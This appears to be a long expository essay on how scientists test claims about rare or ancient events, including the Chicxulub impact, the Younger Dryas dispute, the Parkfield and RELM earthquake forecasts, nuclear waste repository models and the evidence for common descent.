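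In 2016 an expedition drilled into the ring of peaks inside the Chicxulub crater. The cores contained granite that the impact had lifted from deep in the crust, and later work found the iridium layer in sediment just above the impact debris. The cores also contained almost no sulphur-bearing minerals, although these are abundant in the rocks around the crater. The impact had probably vaporised them into a haze that blocked sunlight. The 1980 paper had relied on dust to explain the extinctions and did not include this mechanism. The hypothesis that Deccan volcanism caused the extinctions did not predict any of these features.

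Fischer-Gödde, Tusch and colleagues (2024), in *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid*, measured another rare metal, ruthenium, at three boundary sites. Its isotopes matched those of asteroids that formed beyond the orbit of Jupiter. If Deccan lava had supplied the metal, they should have matched those of the Earth's mantle. Five other impacts of the past 470 million years left a different signature, so the method does not give the same answer everywhere. The isotopes show where the metal in the clay came from, but not what killed the dinosaurs.

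### How much the volcanoes contributed

Hardly anyone now denies the impact. The remaining dispute is over how much volcanism contributed to the extinction, and it depends mainly on when the Deccan Traps released their gas. In 2019 two teams dated the lavas by different methods. Blair Schoene's team found a large pulse that began tens of thousands of years before the extinction, while Courtney Sprain's estimated that about three-quarters of the lava erupted after it. Lava is only a proxy for gas, which can escape before the lava erupts.

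In 2020 Pincelli Hull and colleagues compared ocean temperature records with simulations of volcanic gas emissions. They attributed a warming of about 2°C to the eruptions and found that it had ended before the extinction. If volcanic gas had been the main cause, species should have died during that warming, but the plankton disappeared at the iridium layer. Gerta Keller, who has long argued for volcanism, disputes the dating of the impact relative to the extinction. In 2023 Alexander Cox and Brenhin Keller used a computer to infer gas emissions from the sediment record, and concluded that Deccan gas could explain the temperature and carbon data without a large burst from the impact. But their data average over thousands of years, so a decade of darkness might leave almost no trace in them. The abrupt loss of plankton favours the impact as the main cause. It is still unclear whether earlier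 eruptions had weakened the ecosystems or later ones slowed their recovery.

### The Younger Dryas impact hypothesis

About 12,900 years ago, as the last ice age was ending, the North Atlantic region returned to near-glacial cold for some 1,200 years, a period geologists call the Younger Dryas. Around the same time, mammoths and many other large animals disappeared from North America. In 2007 Richard Firestone and colleagues proposed that a comet or similar object had exploded over the continent, destabilised the ice sheet and set off the cooling. They reported that a thin layer at a series of sites contained unusual amounts of magnetic grains with iridium, tiny magnetic spherules, charcoal, soot, nanodiamonds and other material.

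Other researchers tried to reproduce these markers. Todd Surovell, François Paquay, Tyrone Daulton and David Meltzer led some of the critical studies, and Malcolm LeCompte, Charles Kinzie and James Kennett led studies defending the hypothesis.

| Claim | Critics' results | Defenders' answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak in magnetic spherules | Surovell's team found none unique to the layer across seven sites (2009) | LeCompte's team found peaks and blamed Surovell's laboratory procedure (2012) |
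| Iridium from space | Paquay's team found no extraterrestrial signature (2009) | Others reported a platinum peak in Greenland ice (2013) and later at North American sites |
| Nanodiamonds | Daulton's team found that supposed diamonds were other forms of carbon (2010) | Kinzie's team reported nanodiamonds on three continents (2014) |
| One layer of one age | Meltzer's team could confirm the date at only 3 of 29 sites (2014) | Kennett's team fitted a single date to 23 sites with a statistical model (2015) |

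In 2023 Vance Holliday and colleagues published what they called a comprehensive refutation of the hypothesis that an impact caused the Younger Dryas cooling. They argued that many of the supposed impact markers have ordinary sources, that nobody had shown the layer containing them to be the same age everywhere, and that the cooling needs no special cause. Greenland ice contains evidence of some two dozen abrupt climate shifts during the last ice age, so another one is about as likely without an impact as with one. Martin Sweatman, James Powell and Allen West replied in 2024 that the critics had misrepresented the evidence and ignored successful replications. Holliday's group rejected the reply.

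The platinum is the defenders' best evidence because other laboratories have also found it. It is evidence of an unusual event, but not necessarily an impact, since the Greenland peak has far more platinum relative to iridium than ordinary meteorites do. In 2025, a team led from Durham University dated the peak to about 45 years after the cooling began, too late for its source to have caused the cooling, and proposed that the platinum came from an Icelandic eruption instead.

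No crater from the proposed impact has been found either. In 2018 geologists announced a crater 31 km wide under the Hiawatha Glacier in Greenland, and supporters of the hypothesis saw it as a candidate. Four years later another team dated it to about 58 million years ago. Defenders say that an explosion in the air, or a strike on an ice sheet two kilometres thick, need not leave a crater. That is possible, but a crater would be the most decisive trace, and without one the hypothesis has to rest on other evidence.

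The Cretaceous impact and scabland flood claims held up when people who doubted them looked for themselves, whereas results from the Younger Dryas layer have depended on who did the laboratory work. Other laboratories kept finding the iridium at the Cretaceous boundary, and the layer contained shocked quartz, which has no known ordinary source. Sceptics who drove out to the scabland with Flint in 1940 could see bars and canyons that the streams he proposed did not explain. The Younger Dryas markers, however, tend to have everyday sources, such as wildfires for charcoal and a constant fall of cosmic dust for some spherules. The lack of a crater does not by itself set the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis apart, because the Alvarez team went eleven years without one, and neither does initial rejection.

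It also mattered that the winning hypotheses became more specific. Researchers traced Bretz's flood to a lake of known volume and identified the asteroid's crater, impact date and chemical type. The Younger Dryas hypothesis has shifted from an object that supplied iridium to one that supplied platinum, and from one event to possibly many explosions across several continents. Each change may be reasonable, but such flexibility makes a hypothesis less credible, just as having many adjustable settings makes a climate model less credible.

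### Why vindications are a poor guide

In a 2022 article on the Younger Dryas dispute, Powell argued that scientists had rejected the impact hypothesis prematurely, as they once did continental drift and the impact origin of craters. The cases of Bretz and the Alvarezes could be used to make the same argument. The weakness of this argument is that all its examples come from the small set of rejected ideas that were later accepted. Popular histories rarely cover proposed catastrophes that turned out not to have happened.

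The same sources also record explanations that failed. James Dwight Dana, a leading American geologist of the nineteenth century, attributed landforms in the Connecticut valley to a giant flood from melting ice. Flint built his reputation partly by showing that Dana was wrong. He had already refuted a very similar hypothesis when he encountered Bretz's flood, so his doubt was not mere prejudice. William Hobbs spent two field seasons trying to prove that a lobe of the ice sheet had shaped the scabland, and published his account privately after reviewers rejected it.

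Before 1980, scientists had attributed the end-Cretaceous extinction to causes including an exploding star, a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field and a flood of fresh water from an Arctic lake. Luis Alvarez later recalled an editor saying that he had already published quite a few explanations of the extinction, so all but one had to be wrong. The editor still published Alvarez's paper proposing an asteroid impact.

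Suppose that scientists reject 100 catastrophe hypotheses and that five are true. If people remember four of the five true hypotheses and only two of the 95 false ones, two-thirds of the remembered cases will be vindications, although only 5% of the rejected hypotheses were true. These numbers are invented, and nobody has compiled the full list that would give the real ones, but this kind of selective memory clearly makes people overestimate how often rejected hypotheses turn out to be true. Rejection is weak evidence about whether a hypothesis is true, and scientists have to use the markers in the layer to decide.

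### Rates of catastrophe, and the events nobody could find

Alvarez and colleagues calculated how often large asteroids hit the Earth. They estimated that about 700 asteroids wider than 1 km cross the Earth's orbit. The number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the diameter, so about seven should be wider than 10 km. Each of these hits the Earth about once in 200 million years on average, which gives one large impact about every 30 million years. They adopted a more cautious estimate of one every 100 million years, and noted that it fitted the five great extinctions of the past 570 million years. That match now looks weaker, because no mass extinction other than the end-Cretaceous one has a comparably well-supported link to an impact. The largest, at the end of the Permian period, coincides with huge eruptions in Siberia.

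The geological record is also incomplete, because erosion wears craters away and others are lost when the sea floor sinks into the mantle. Researchers can still use the record to estimate how often impacts happen, though the estimate is open to dispute. Nobody has a comparable rate for catastrophes caused by AI.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a less obvious gap in a 2010 paper on what they called the "anthropic shadow". Anyone who studies the past lives on a planet where observers evolved and survived, so nobody will ever find in their own past an event that would have prevented them. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain catastrophe happened during some period, and $Q$ the probability that observers would still exist afterwards. Assume that without the catastrophe they would certainly exist. The probability that observers find the catastrophe in their past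 is then

$$\Pr(\text{catastrophe}\,|\,\text{observers}) = \frac{PQ}{PQ + 1 - P}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $Q$ is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so survivors would underestimate the event's probability by a factor of 5.5. As $Q$ approaches zero, so does the chance that an observer finds the event in their past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people who rely on the Earth's history will underestimate the most lethal risks. Records that don't depend on anyone's survival, such as craters on the Moon or counts of asteroids, avoid this bias.

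The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that there is no such bias in estimating the risk. Suppose a fatal catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening by now under one hypothesis and a 1% chance under another. Every observer finds a past without one, so the empty record alone can't favour either hypothesis. But observers were about twice as likely to survive under the safer hypothesis (0.99 against 0.50). Someone who counts their own existence as evidence therefore ends up with the same odds as someone who ignored the selection effect. The dispute then depends on whether existing counts as evidence, which philosophers still disagree about.

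The length of time humans have survived gives a rough check on the risk of natural extinction. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that if the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes were above one in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. They tested several models of observer bias and judged it unlikely to change the answer much.

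The selection effect can also make catastrophes look more common than they are. Mammals spread after the dinosaurs died out, and without the Chicxulub impact humans might not have evolved. Suppose the impact had a 50% chance of happening, and that observers like us had a 40% chance of evolving if it happened and a 10% chance if it didn't. Then 80% of such observers would find the impact in their past, although it had only a 50% chance of happening.

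## Forecasting rare events: earthquakes and buried nuclear waste

Forecasts also start from an estimate of how often catastrophes happened in the past. Engineers who design a nuclear power station need to know how hard the ground beneath it may shake, and people who bury nuclear waste need to know where it will be in thousands of years. Both groups have to make decisions long before anyone can observe the outcome.

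### The Parkfield forecast

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. The last two had the same epicentre and magnitude, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 shock. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, explained the series with a simple model. Steady movement of the Earth's plates loads the fault until the rock fails. The earthquake releases a fixed amount of stress, and the cycle starts again. In this model, an earthquake can be triggered early but cannot come late.

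The 1934 earthquake had come about ten years too soon, so Bakun and Lindh left it out of the calculation. A straight line through the other five dates put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years either side. They concluded that it should occur before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993), this was the first earthquake prediction that the US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved. Scientists installed a dense network of instruments around Parkfield, but the earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004.

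Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, had already objected that the regularity depended on leaving out the 1934 earthquake, and that the forecast ignored less contrived explanations of the same dates. He also pointed out that the interval was two-sided, so half of its 5% chance of error covered an earthquake before late 1982, which everyone in 1985 knew had not happened. Putting the whole 5% at the late end would have made the deadline October 1991.

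Keeping 1934 in makes the forecast much wider. The intervals between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of about 7 years. A forecaster who treats them as random draws from a bell curve still gets 1988 as the central date, but the 95% range runs from about 1967 to 2010. The real date falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to have helped anyone plan.

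Bakun and Lindh knew that their sample was small. In a note at the end of their paper, they warned that the interval's significance was "extremely limited" and used another method to calculate a 67% probability of an earthquake by spring 1993. If earthquakes struck at random at their average rate, the probability was 31%. The probability of no earthquake by then was therefore 5% under the headline forecast, 33% under the alternative and 69% under random timing. The likelihood ratio is about 14 for random timing over the headline forecast, but only about 2 for random timing over the alternative. The missed deadline is strong evidence against the stated confidence but only weak evidence against the idea that Parkfield earthquakes are somewhat regular.

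The earthquake matched only part of the forecast. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that it had a magnitude of 6.0 and stayed within the expected stretch of fault. But the fault broke towards the north-west, not the south-east as it had before, and the instruments detected no warning signs. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, deny that the earthquake was a late success for the prediction. They argue that an earthquake of this general description was reasonably likely by chance, and that the prediction had been too vague about what would count. They also complain that later versions of the recurrence model have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to falsify.

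### Forecasts that nobody can adjust

In the early 2000s a group of seismologists working on Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) designed a test that left less room for such arguments. They divided California and a margin around it into cells 0.1 degrees wide, roughly 10 km, and magnitudes into bands of 0.1. Each team stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more it expected in each cell and band over five years, and deposited these numbers before 1 January 2006. The organisers then scored the forecasts using an agreed set of tests and earthquake catalogue.

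Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, distinguish a prospective test from a "pseudo-prospective" one, in which a modeller uses only data from before the test period but already knows what happened during it. That knowledge can leak into the model, as it can in a climate hindcast.

A common way to compare two forecasts, A and B, is the information gain per earthquake:

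$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\lambda_A(i)}{\lambda_B(i)} - \frac{\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of earthquakes that happened, $\lambda_A(i)$ is the number that A expected in the cell and band where earthquake $i$ struck, and $\Lambda_A$ is the total number A expected. If both teams expected the same total but A's number was twice B's wherever an earthquake struck, the gain is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The last term stops a team from winning by raising all its numbers. If B's total was exactly right and A doubled all of B's numbers, A's gain would be 0.69 − 1 = −0.31.

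There are other reasonable rules for picking the best forecast. Sachs, Lee and colleagues (2012) considered two in *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*. One counts the cells in which a forecast gave a higher number than any other entry, and the other averages the forecast's numbers over the cells where earthquakes occurred. A forecast that is slightly ahead in many cells can win by one rule and lose by the other, so the organisers need to choose the rule before the results come in.

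By January 2011, 31 qualifying earthquakes had occurred. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, scored 17 forecasts against them and found that the best came from Agnès Helmstetter's team. It was a map of small earthquakes (magnitude 2 and above) since 1981, smoothed to fill the gaps between them. Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues (2009), in *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*, explain that large earthquakes occur on average near where small ones do. Many of the models built on mapped faults or measured ground deformation did worse, although they contain more geology.

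Forecasts that did well over one five-year period did not always do as well over the next. Strader and colleagues scored the forecasts again for 2011 to 2015 and found that several, including Helmstetter's, had predicted too many earthquakes. The predicted locations were still about right, and Helmstetter's forecast still beat the two models that the US Geological Survey had built for its hazard estimates.

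The RELM group's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), extended the method to other countries and to next-day forecasts. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) counted more than 400 models and model versions under test in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of results so far in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. The 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018 without human intervention, and the main analysis scored 21 of them against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Most of the successful models are based on how aftershocks cluster around earlier earthquakes and then die away. Fifteen of the 21 got the locations right, and newer models tended to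 perform better than older ones.

For the total number of earthquakes, 20 of the 21 passed, but only two of them passed when Bayona and colleagues assumed that earthquakes occur independently of one another. The other 18 passed when the researchers used a distribution with a wider spread. The wider spread is more realistic, because earthquakes cluster, but it also makes it easier for a mediocre model to pass.

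All the models then running forecast too few earthquakes on the days of the biggest sequences, including the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010. They issued their forecasts at midnight and could not predict a large shock, so they became useful only after it had happened. Schorlemmer and colleagues accept that testing claims about how large earthquakes behave over the long term may take decades or centuries in any one region, and that nobody can readily test claims about the largest earthquake a fault can produce.

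### How long a test takes

Suppose a hazard map implies that strong shaking, above some stated level, hits a certain town once in 1,000 years on average. If the map is right and the events are random, the probability of seeing none in $t$ years is

$$\Pr(\text{none in } t \text{ years}) = e^{-t/1000}$$

This falls to 5% after about 3,000 years. Someone who suspects the map exaggerates the danger would have to wait that long for a quiet record to count against it at the usual 5% standard.

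The opposite error can show up sooner, but only with luck. If the map is right, the probability of at least one event in the first 51 years is 5%, so strong shaking in that time would be evidence that the map understates the danger. But if the true rate were one in 100 years, ten times the claimed rate, the chance of an event in that time would still be only about 40%, so half a century of records would probably not reveal the error.

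Pooling data from many towns shortens the time needed to test a hazard map. With 100 independent towns, each with a claimed rate of one event in 1,000 years, 30 years of observation provide 3,000 town-years. If the map is right, the towns should see about three events in total, with a 5% chance of none. If the true rate is ten times higher, they should see about 30, which is easy to distinguish from three.

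The towns have to be far enough apart that one earthquake doesn't shake several of them. If the 100 towns form 20 groups that shake together, the wait is 150 years. Pooling the towns also tests only the average, so a map could pass while badly understating the danger to one city. The same arithmetic applies to AI behaviours too rare to appear in a developer's tests.

### Rocks that have not fallen

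Geologists can test a forecast for a single site without a long wait if the site already holds a record of thousands of years. In the 1990s James Brune of the University of Nevada, Reno, began surveying boulders that weathering has left standing on narrow bases. If a boulder that strong shaking would have toppled is still standing, the site has not shaken that strongly since the boulder became precarious.

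The boulder's geometry gives a rough threshold for toppling. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the vertical and a line from the boulder's tipping edge to its centre of mass. A steady sideways acceleration tips the boulder once it exceeds $g\tan\alpha$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. For an angle of 20 degrees, this is 0.36 $g$. Earthquake shaking reverses direction many times a second, so a brief peak above the threshold may only rock the boulder. Researchers therefore use shaking tables and simulations to estimate the chance that it falls.

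Suppose a boulder has been precariously balanced for 10,000 years, and a hazard map implies that shaking strong enough to topple it occurs there every 2,000 years on average. If the map is right, the probability that the boulder would still be standing is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. If such shaking occurs every 10,000 years on average, the probability is about 37%. The standing boulder therefore favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of more than 50.

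That calculation has two weak points. First, soil may have supported the rock until recently, so it may have been precarious for much less time than it has existed. Researchers therefore measure beryllium-10, which cosmic rays produce in exposed rock, to estimate when the pedestal emerged from the soil. Second, geologists look for boulders that are still standing. If 100 boulders in widely separated places each had a 0.7% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 50%. A whole field of standing boulders is therefore strong evidence, but a single one is weak evidence unless researchers know how many others fell.

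A boulder that is still standing sets an upper limit on past shaking but no lower limit, so it can show that a map overstates the danger but not that a map understates it. In 2020 Anna Rood and colleagues used boulders near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California to reject hazard models under which the boulders should have fallen. This roughly halved the uncertainty in the estimate of the shaking expected once in 10,000 years on average, and lowered the mean estimate by about a quarter.

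Boulders can also lead researchers to question their assumptions about faults. In 2015 Lisa Grant Ludwig's team examined boulders that were still standing only a few kilometres from the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults, where large earthquakes should have knocked them down. The team suggested that ruptures sometimes jump from one fault to the other there, which would weaken the shaking between them.

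### Waste that must stay put for a million years

Spent nuclear fuel remains dangerous for much longer than any boulder has stood. The United States planned to bury its spent fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the government's first limit on radiation doses to people nearby covered only 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court rejected that cut-off because the National Academy of Sciences had advised covering the period of highest risk, which could come hundreds of thousands of years later. The Environmental Protection Agency then extended the standard to a million years. The Department of Energy calculated doses well below the limits and applied for a licence in 2008, but the government abandoned the project two years later.

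Nobody can test a million-year forecast by waiting, so engineers use a procedure called performance assessment. They list everything that might affect the repository, such as rain, corrosion, earthquakes, volcanoes and people drilling for water or minerals. They drop events with less than about one chance in 10,000 of occurring in 10,000 years. For the rest, they build a chain of models to estimate how much water reaches the tunnels, how fast the containers corrode, how the waste dissolves and moves through the rock, and what dose a person living nearby would receive. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so they give each of these a range of possible values, run the chain hundreds of times with different random draws, and compare the average dose with the legal limit.

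Some of the inputs come from expert judgement. In 1996 a panel of ten experts estimated the chance that a new volcano would break through the Yucca Mountain repository. Their average was about 1.5 in 100 million per year, or about 1.5% over a million years. By the same arithmetic as for the town, the site would have to go about 200 million years without a new volcano breaking through before its record could count against this rate.

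Other links in the chain can be checked. In the 1990s, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory reported finding chlorine-36 from atmospheric bomb tests in rock from a tunnel about 300 metres down. If they were right, some water had travelled from the surface in under 50 years, much faster than most earlier estimates. A later study failed to reproduce the result, and the disagreement was never fully resolved.

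Engineers also look for natural analogues, places where a similar process has gone on naturally for a very long time. The most famous is at Oklo in Gabon. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium ore from the mine contained slightly less uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, than normal. They worked out that about two billion years ago, when that isotope was more plentiful, groundwater had allowed parts of the deposit to work as nuclear reactors for hundreds of thousands of years. The reactors produced plutonium and many of the same waste products as a power station, but without containers. The plutonium decayed almost where it formed, and the rare-earth elements hardly moved. Krypton, xenon, iodine and much of the caesium escaped.

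Oklo is good evidence that uranium ore in the right rock can hold some kinds of waste for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence about a particular repository. The ore lay in conditions with little oxygen, which keep uranium from dissolving, whereas Yucca Mountain's tunnels would have been above the water table, where air reaches the waste. Oklo is also subject to a selection effect like that of the boulders, because geologists can study only the deposits that survived and would not find other natural reactors if they had leaked away completely.

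### Confirmed in part, never verified

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz published *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* in *Science*. They objected to government agencies and modellers calling such models "verified" or "validated". They argued that verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where every relevant quantity is known. A nuclear waste repository is an open system, because hydrologists measure the rock at only a few boreholes and must infer the rest, and because water, heat and people can enter from outside.

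Oreskes and colleagues also argued that a mismatch with the measurements does not show which part of the model is at fault, a difficulty Cleland later raised about failed predictions. A match may come from errors that cancel, as in Mitchell's 1970 climate projection, and a different model might have matched the same data. Agreement therefore confirms a model only partially. More matches, and more varied ones, make the model more likely to be sound but never prove it. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that models are most useful for challenging what scientists believe and for showing which measurements are needed.

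One objection is that no theory about the physical world counts as verified by this standard, including the theories engineers rely on to build bridges, so the argument can't by itself distinguish a good repository model from a bad one. Regulators also need only a model good enough to show that doses will probably stay below a limit, not a true one. This is close to Wendy Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose.

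The reply is fair, but engineers have watched many bridges stand or fall, and nobody has watched a repository for 10,000 years. Groundwater models can be checked over shorter periods. In 1986 the hydrologist Leonard Konikow examined a model that had been fitted to about 40 years of water levels in part of Arizona. Its forecasts for the following decade correlated poorly with what happened. In 2005 John Bredehoeft, another hydrologist, estimated from a limited number of cases that in 20 to 30% of groundwater model studies, a later surprise undermined the basic picture of the site. As with Thompson and Smith's "Big Surprise", engineers can't find such an error by running the model more times.

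Designers put several barriers around the waste so that safety depends less on any one model. Sweden plans to seal its fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them about 500 metres down in granite. The design assumed that copper would hardly corrode in pure water without oxygen, but in 2007 researchers in Stockholm reported that it can. A Swedish court asked for more evidence on corrosion in 2018. By the time the government approved the repository in 2022, other laboratories had repeated the experiments and mostly found little or no lasting corrosion.

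## Agreement between independent lines of evidence: common descent

Several lines of evidence support a claim more strongly than one only if no single error could undermine them all. In 1840 the British scholar William Whewell named agreement between independent lines of evidence "consilience". His main example was Newton's theory of gravity, which Newton based on the motions of the planets and the Moon. The theory also explained why the Earth's axis slowly wobbles, which astronomers had never connected with orbits. Whewell believed that no theory supported in this way had ever turned out to be false.

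Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with a passage from Whewell, who never accepted evolution. Darwin's case for common descent, the claim that different species inherited shared features from common ancestors, combined evidence from fossils, embryos, anatomy and the places where species live. Each could have counted against him. The Galápagos and Cape Verde islands, for instance, have similar volcanic soil and climate. If species had originated separately to suit their surroundings, the two groups of islands should have had similar animals. Instead, Galápagos species resemble those of South America, and Cape Verde species resemble those of Africa.

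Cosmologists now argue similarly from separate measurements of the universe, but biologists have worked especially hard to calculate how strongly such agreement supports a claim.

### Five proteins and 34 million trees

Darwin couldn't say how improbable the agreement would have been without common descent, but in 1982 David Penny, Les Foulds and Michael Hendy found a case where they could. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the same protein differs slightly from one species to another. Biologists can use these differences to build an evolutionary tree, for example by looking for the branching order that needs the fewest changes. Penny's team did this for 11 species, using each of five proteins separately. There are 34,459,425 possible trees for that many species, but if the species share one history, all five proteins should give similar trees.

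The team counted the groupings of species that appear in one tree but not the other, and compared the result with the same count for pairs of random trees (Rodrigo 2009). Each tree of 11 species has eight groupings. Two random trees share about 0.2 groupings on average, and more than three-quarters of random pairs share none. The five proteins gave trees that were similar but not identical, and much closer to each other than random trees would be.

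Rodrigo objects that this was hardly a test of evolution, because if the trees had disagreed, biologists would have looked for an evolutionary explanation, such as gene exchange between species, instead of abandoning evolution. He is probably right, but his objection weakens the evidence from disagreement much more than the evidence from agreement. Suppose the probability of close agreement were only 0.5 under common descent, because of gene exchange, and one in a million under chance. Agreement would then favour common descent by 500,000 to one, while disagreement would count against it by only two to one.

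A more serious limit is that random trees are only one rival to common descent. If separately created species had proteins suited to their ways of life, similar ways of life might produce the same groupings in all five proteins. Rodrigo thinks these tests work best when the rival makes definite predictions. His example is the suggestion by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and his colleague Chandra Wickramasinghe that influenza viruses arrive repeatedly from space. If so, the viruses of successive epidemics need not be closely related, but in 1989 Penny and his colleagues built a tree of influenza viruses and found that they were closely related.

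### Theobald's test of a single origin

Eleven species provide little evidence for or against universal common ancestry, the hypothesis that all known life has one origin. Drawing a tree can't settle the question either. Yonezawa and Hasegawa (2012) point out in *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor* that tree-building programs assume a common ancestor, so they produce a tree from any sequences they are given.

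In 2010 the biochemist Douglas Theobald tested whether all life shares a single ancestor. He used 23 proteins found in all three domains of life: bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but have different chemistry) and eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. He calculated how probable the actual protein sequences were under a model that joined all the species in one tree, and under models that gave some groups separate, unconnected trees. According to Science News' *All present-day life arose from a single ancestor*, a single ancestor was at least 10<sup>2,860</sup> times more probable than several.

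Koonin and Wolf (2010), in *The common ancestry of life*, argued that any sufficiently similar sequences would favor a single family tree. They generated 100 sets of artificial sequences by drawing the amino acid at each position from the frequencies found at some position in real proteins. The sequences in each set were therefore alike, but had no family tree. They then split each set in half and tested whether one tree for the whole set fitted better than a separate tree for each half, and it did in all 100 sets.

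Theobald (2011), in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*, replied by adding two models that can explain similarity but not a pattern of groups within groups. One is a star tree, in which every branch starts from the same point, and the other is a similarity-only model, which is the procedure Koonin and Wolf had used. The table shows the gap between each model and the best one in natural logarithms, so a gap of 6,889 means a likelihood ratio of about 10<sup>2,992</sup>.

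| Model | Real proteins | Koonin and Wolf's artificial sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tree for everything | 0 | 125 |
| Separate trees (best version) | 6,889 | 643 |
| Star tree | 22,170 | 292 |
| Similarity only | 24,432 | 0 |

Theobald concluded that groups within groups, which descent produces, mattered more than similarity in the real proteins. The table supports this but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the model with separate trees also has groups within groups, since it allows all bacteria to be related to one another. The resemblance between the domains distinguishes the single tree from this model, but that resemblance might be due to convergence, in which proteins with separate origins come to resemble one another because they do the same job. Robert Beiko, who reviewed the paper, complained that Theobald had not tested a model with separate origins and convergence.

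Theobald answered that a great many sequences can do the same job, so convergence would rarely produce the same one. Koonin and Wolf make a similar argument. They write that for about 10% of known enzyme functions, life uses two or more proteins with no detectable resemblance to each other. They consider the evidence for universal common ancestry overwhelming and dispute only that Theobald's calculation added to it.

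Later work supported them. De Oliveira Martins and Posada (2014), in *Testing for Universal Common Ancestry*, simulated bacterial and eukaryotic proteins with separate origins, using settings estimated from Theobald's data. Before biologists compare sequences, a program aligns them by inserting gaps so that as many positions as possible match. Theobald's test correctly chose separate origins when the sequences were not aligned, but chose a common ancestor in all 200 simulations after alignment. A method that estimates the alignment and the tree together got the right answer in 86 of 100 simulations, though each took more than a week to compute.

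Theobald had anticipated the problem. He shuffled the real sequences, aligned them again and found a bias of hundreds of units, compared with thousands for his result. De Oliveira Martins and Posada (2016), in *Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry*, reply that comparing scores from different alignments is invalid. They also selected the most similar positions from simulated proteins with separate origins, and found that the test always favoured a common ancestor once the average match exceeded 44%. The match in Theobald's real proteins was about 55%. They acknowledge that this selection makes the simulation artificial, but it suggests that Theobald's test would have favoured a common ancestor even if his proteins had separate origins.

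### Tests that similarity alone can't pass

White, Zhong and Penny (2013), in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, tested whether the proteins of two groups become more alike further back in time. They should if the groups have a common ancestor, whereas proteins that started out different and converged should be more alike today.

In one comparison, White and colleagues took 24 monocots (grasses, lilies and their relatives) and 44 eudicots (most other flowering plants). For each of 51 proteins, they estimated the ancestral sequence of each group without using data from the other. They then checked whether the two ancestral sequences were more alike than the sequences in the 1,056 possible pairs of living species, one from each group. Across the 51 proteins, the probability of such strong results by chance was about 2 in 10<sup>19</sup>. When they compared the ancestral sequences of two different proteins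 as a control, the effect disappeared.

White and colleagues combined eight comparisons of this kind into a probability of about 10<sup>−132</sup>. This figure is too extreme, because their formula requires independent tests and their comparisons overlap. For example, they compared 22 birds with 9 others, then compared all 31 with a third group. Still, even the weakest of the eight comparisons gave a probability of about one in a million. All eight concern plants, green algae or animals, so they do not test whether the three domains of life have a common origin.

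Darwin thought that features suited to a way of life are almost worthless as evidence of ancestry, because unrelated species can acquire them separately. Similarities with no function avoid this problem. Some changes in DNA are silent, meaning they leave the protein the same. Bontrager, Larget and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Evidence for Common Ancestry*, looked for signs of common ancestry among primates at sites where such changes occur. Baum and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical evidence for common ancestry: Application to primates*, tested two hypotheses, that each primate species had a separate origin and that each primate family did. They overwhelmingly rejected both and reported that the companion studies agreed.

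### Viral insertions and a fused chromosome

Retroviruses copy themselves into the DNA of the cells they infect. If one does so in a cell that gives rise to eggs or sperm, descendants can inherit the copy at the same position. Remnants of such insertions make up about 8% of human DNA, and chimpanzees have almost all of them at the same positions. The human genome has about three billion positions. Even if retroviruses preferred some of them so strongly that two separate insertions had a one in three million chance of matching, a single match would be strong evidence of inheritance, and humans and chimpanzees share thousands.

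This line of evidence could have contradicted the accepted tree, and one virus seemed to at first. It left many copies in chimpanzees and gorillas but none in humans, although chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas. When Evan Eichler's team mapped the copies in 2005, nearly all were at different positions in the two apes, which suggests that the virus infected each lineage separately.

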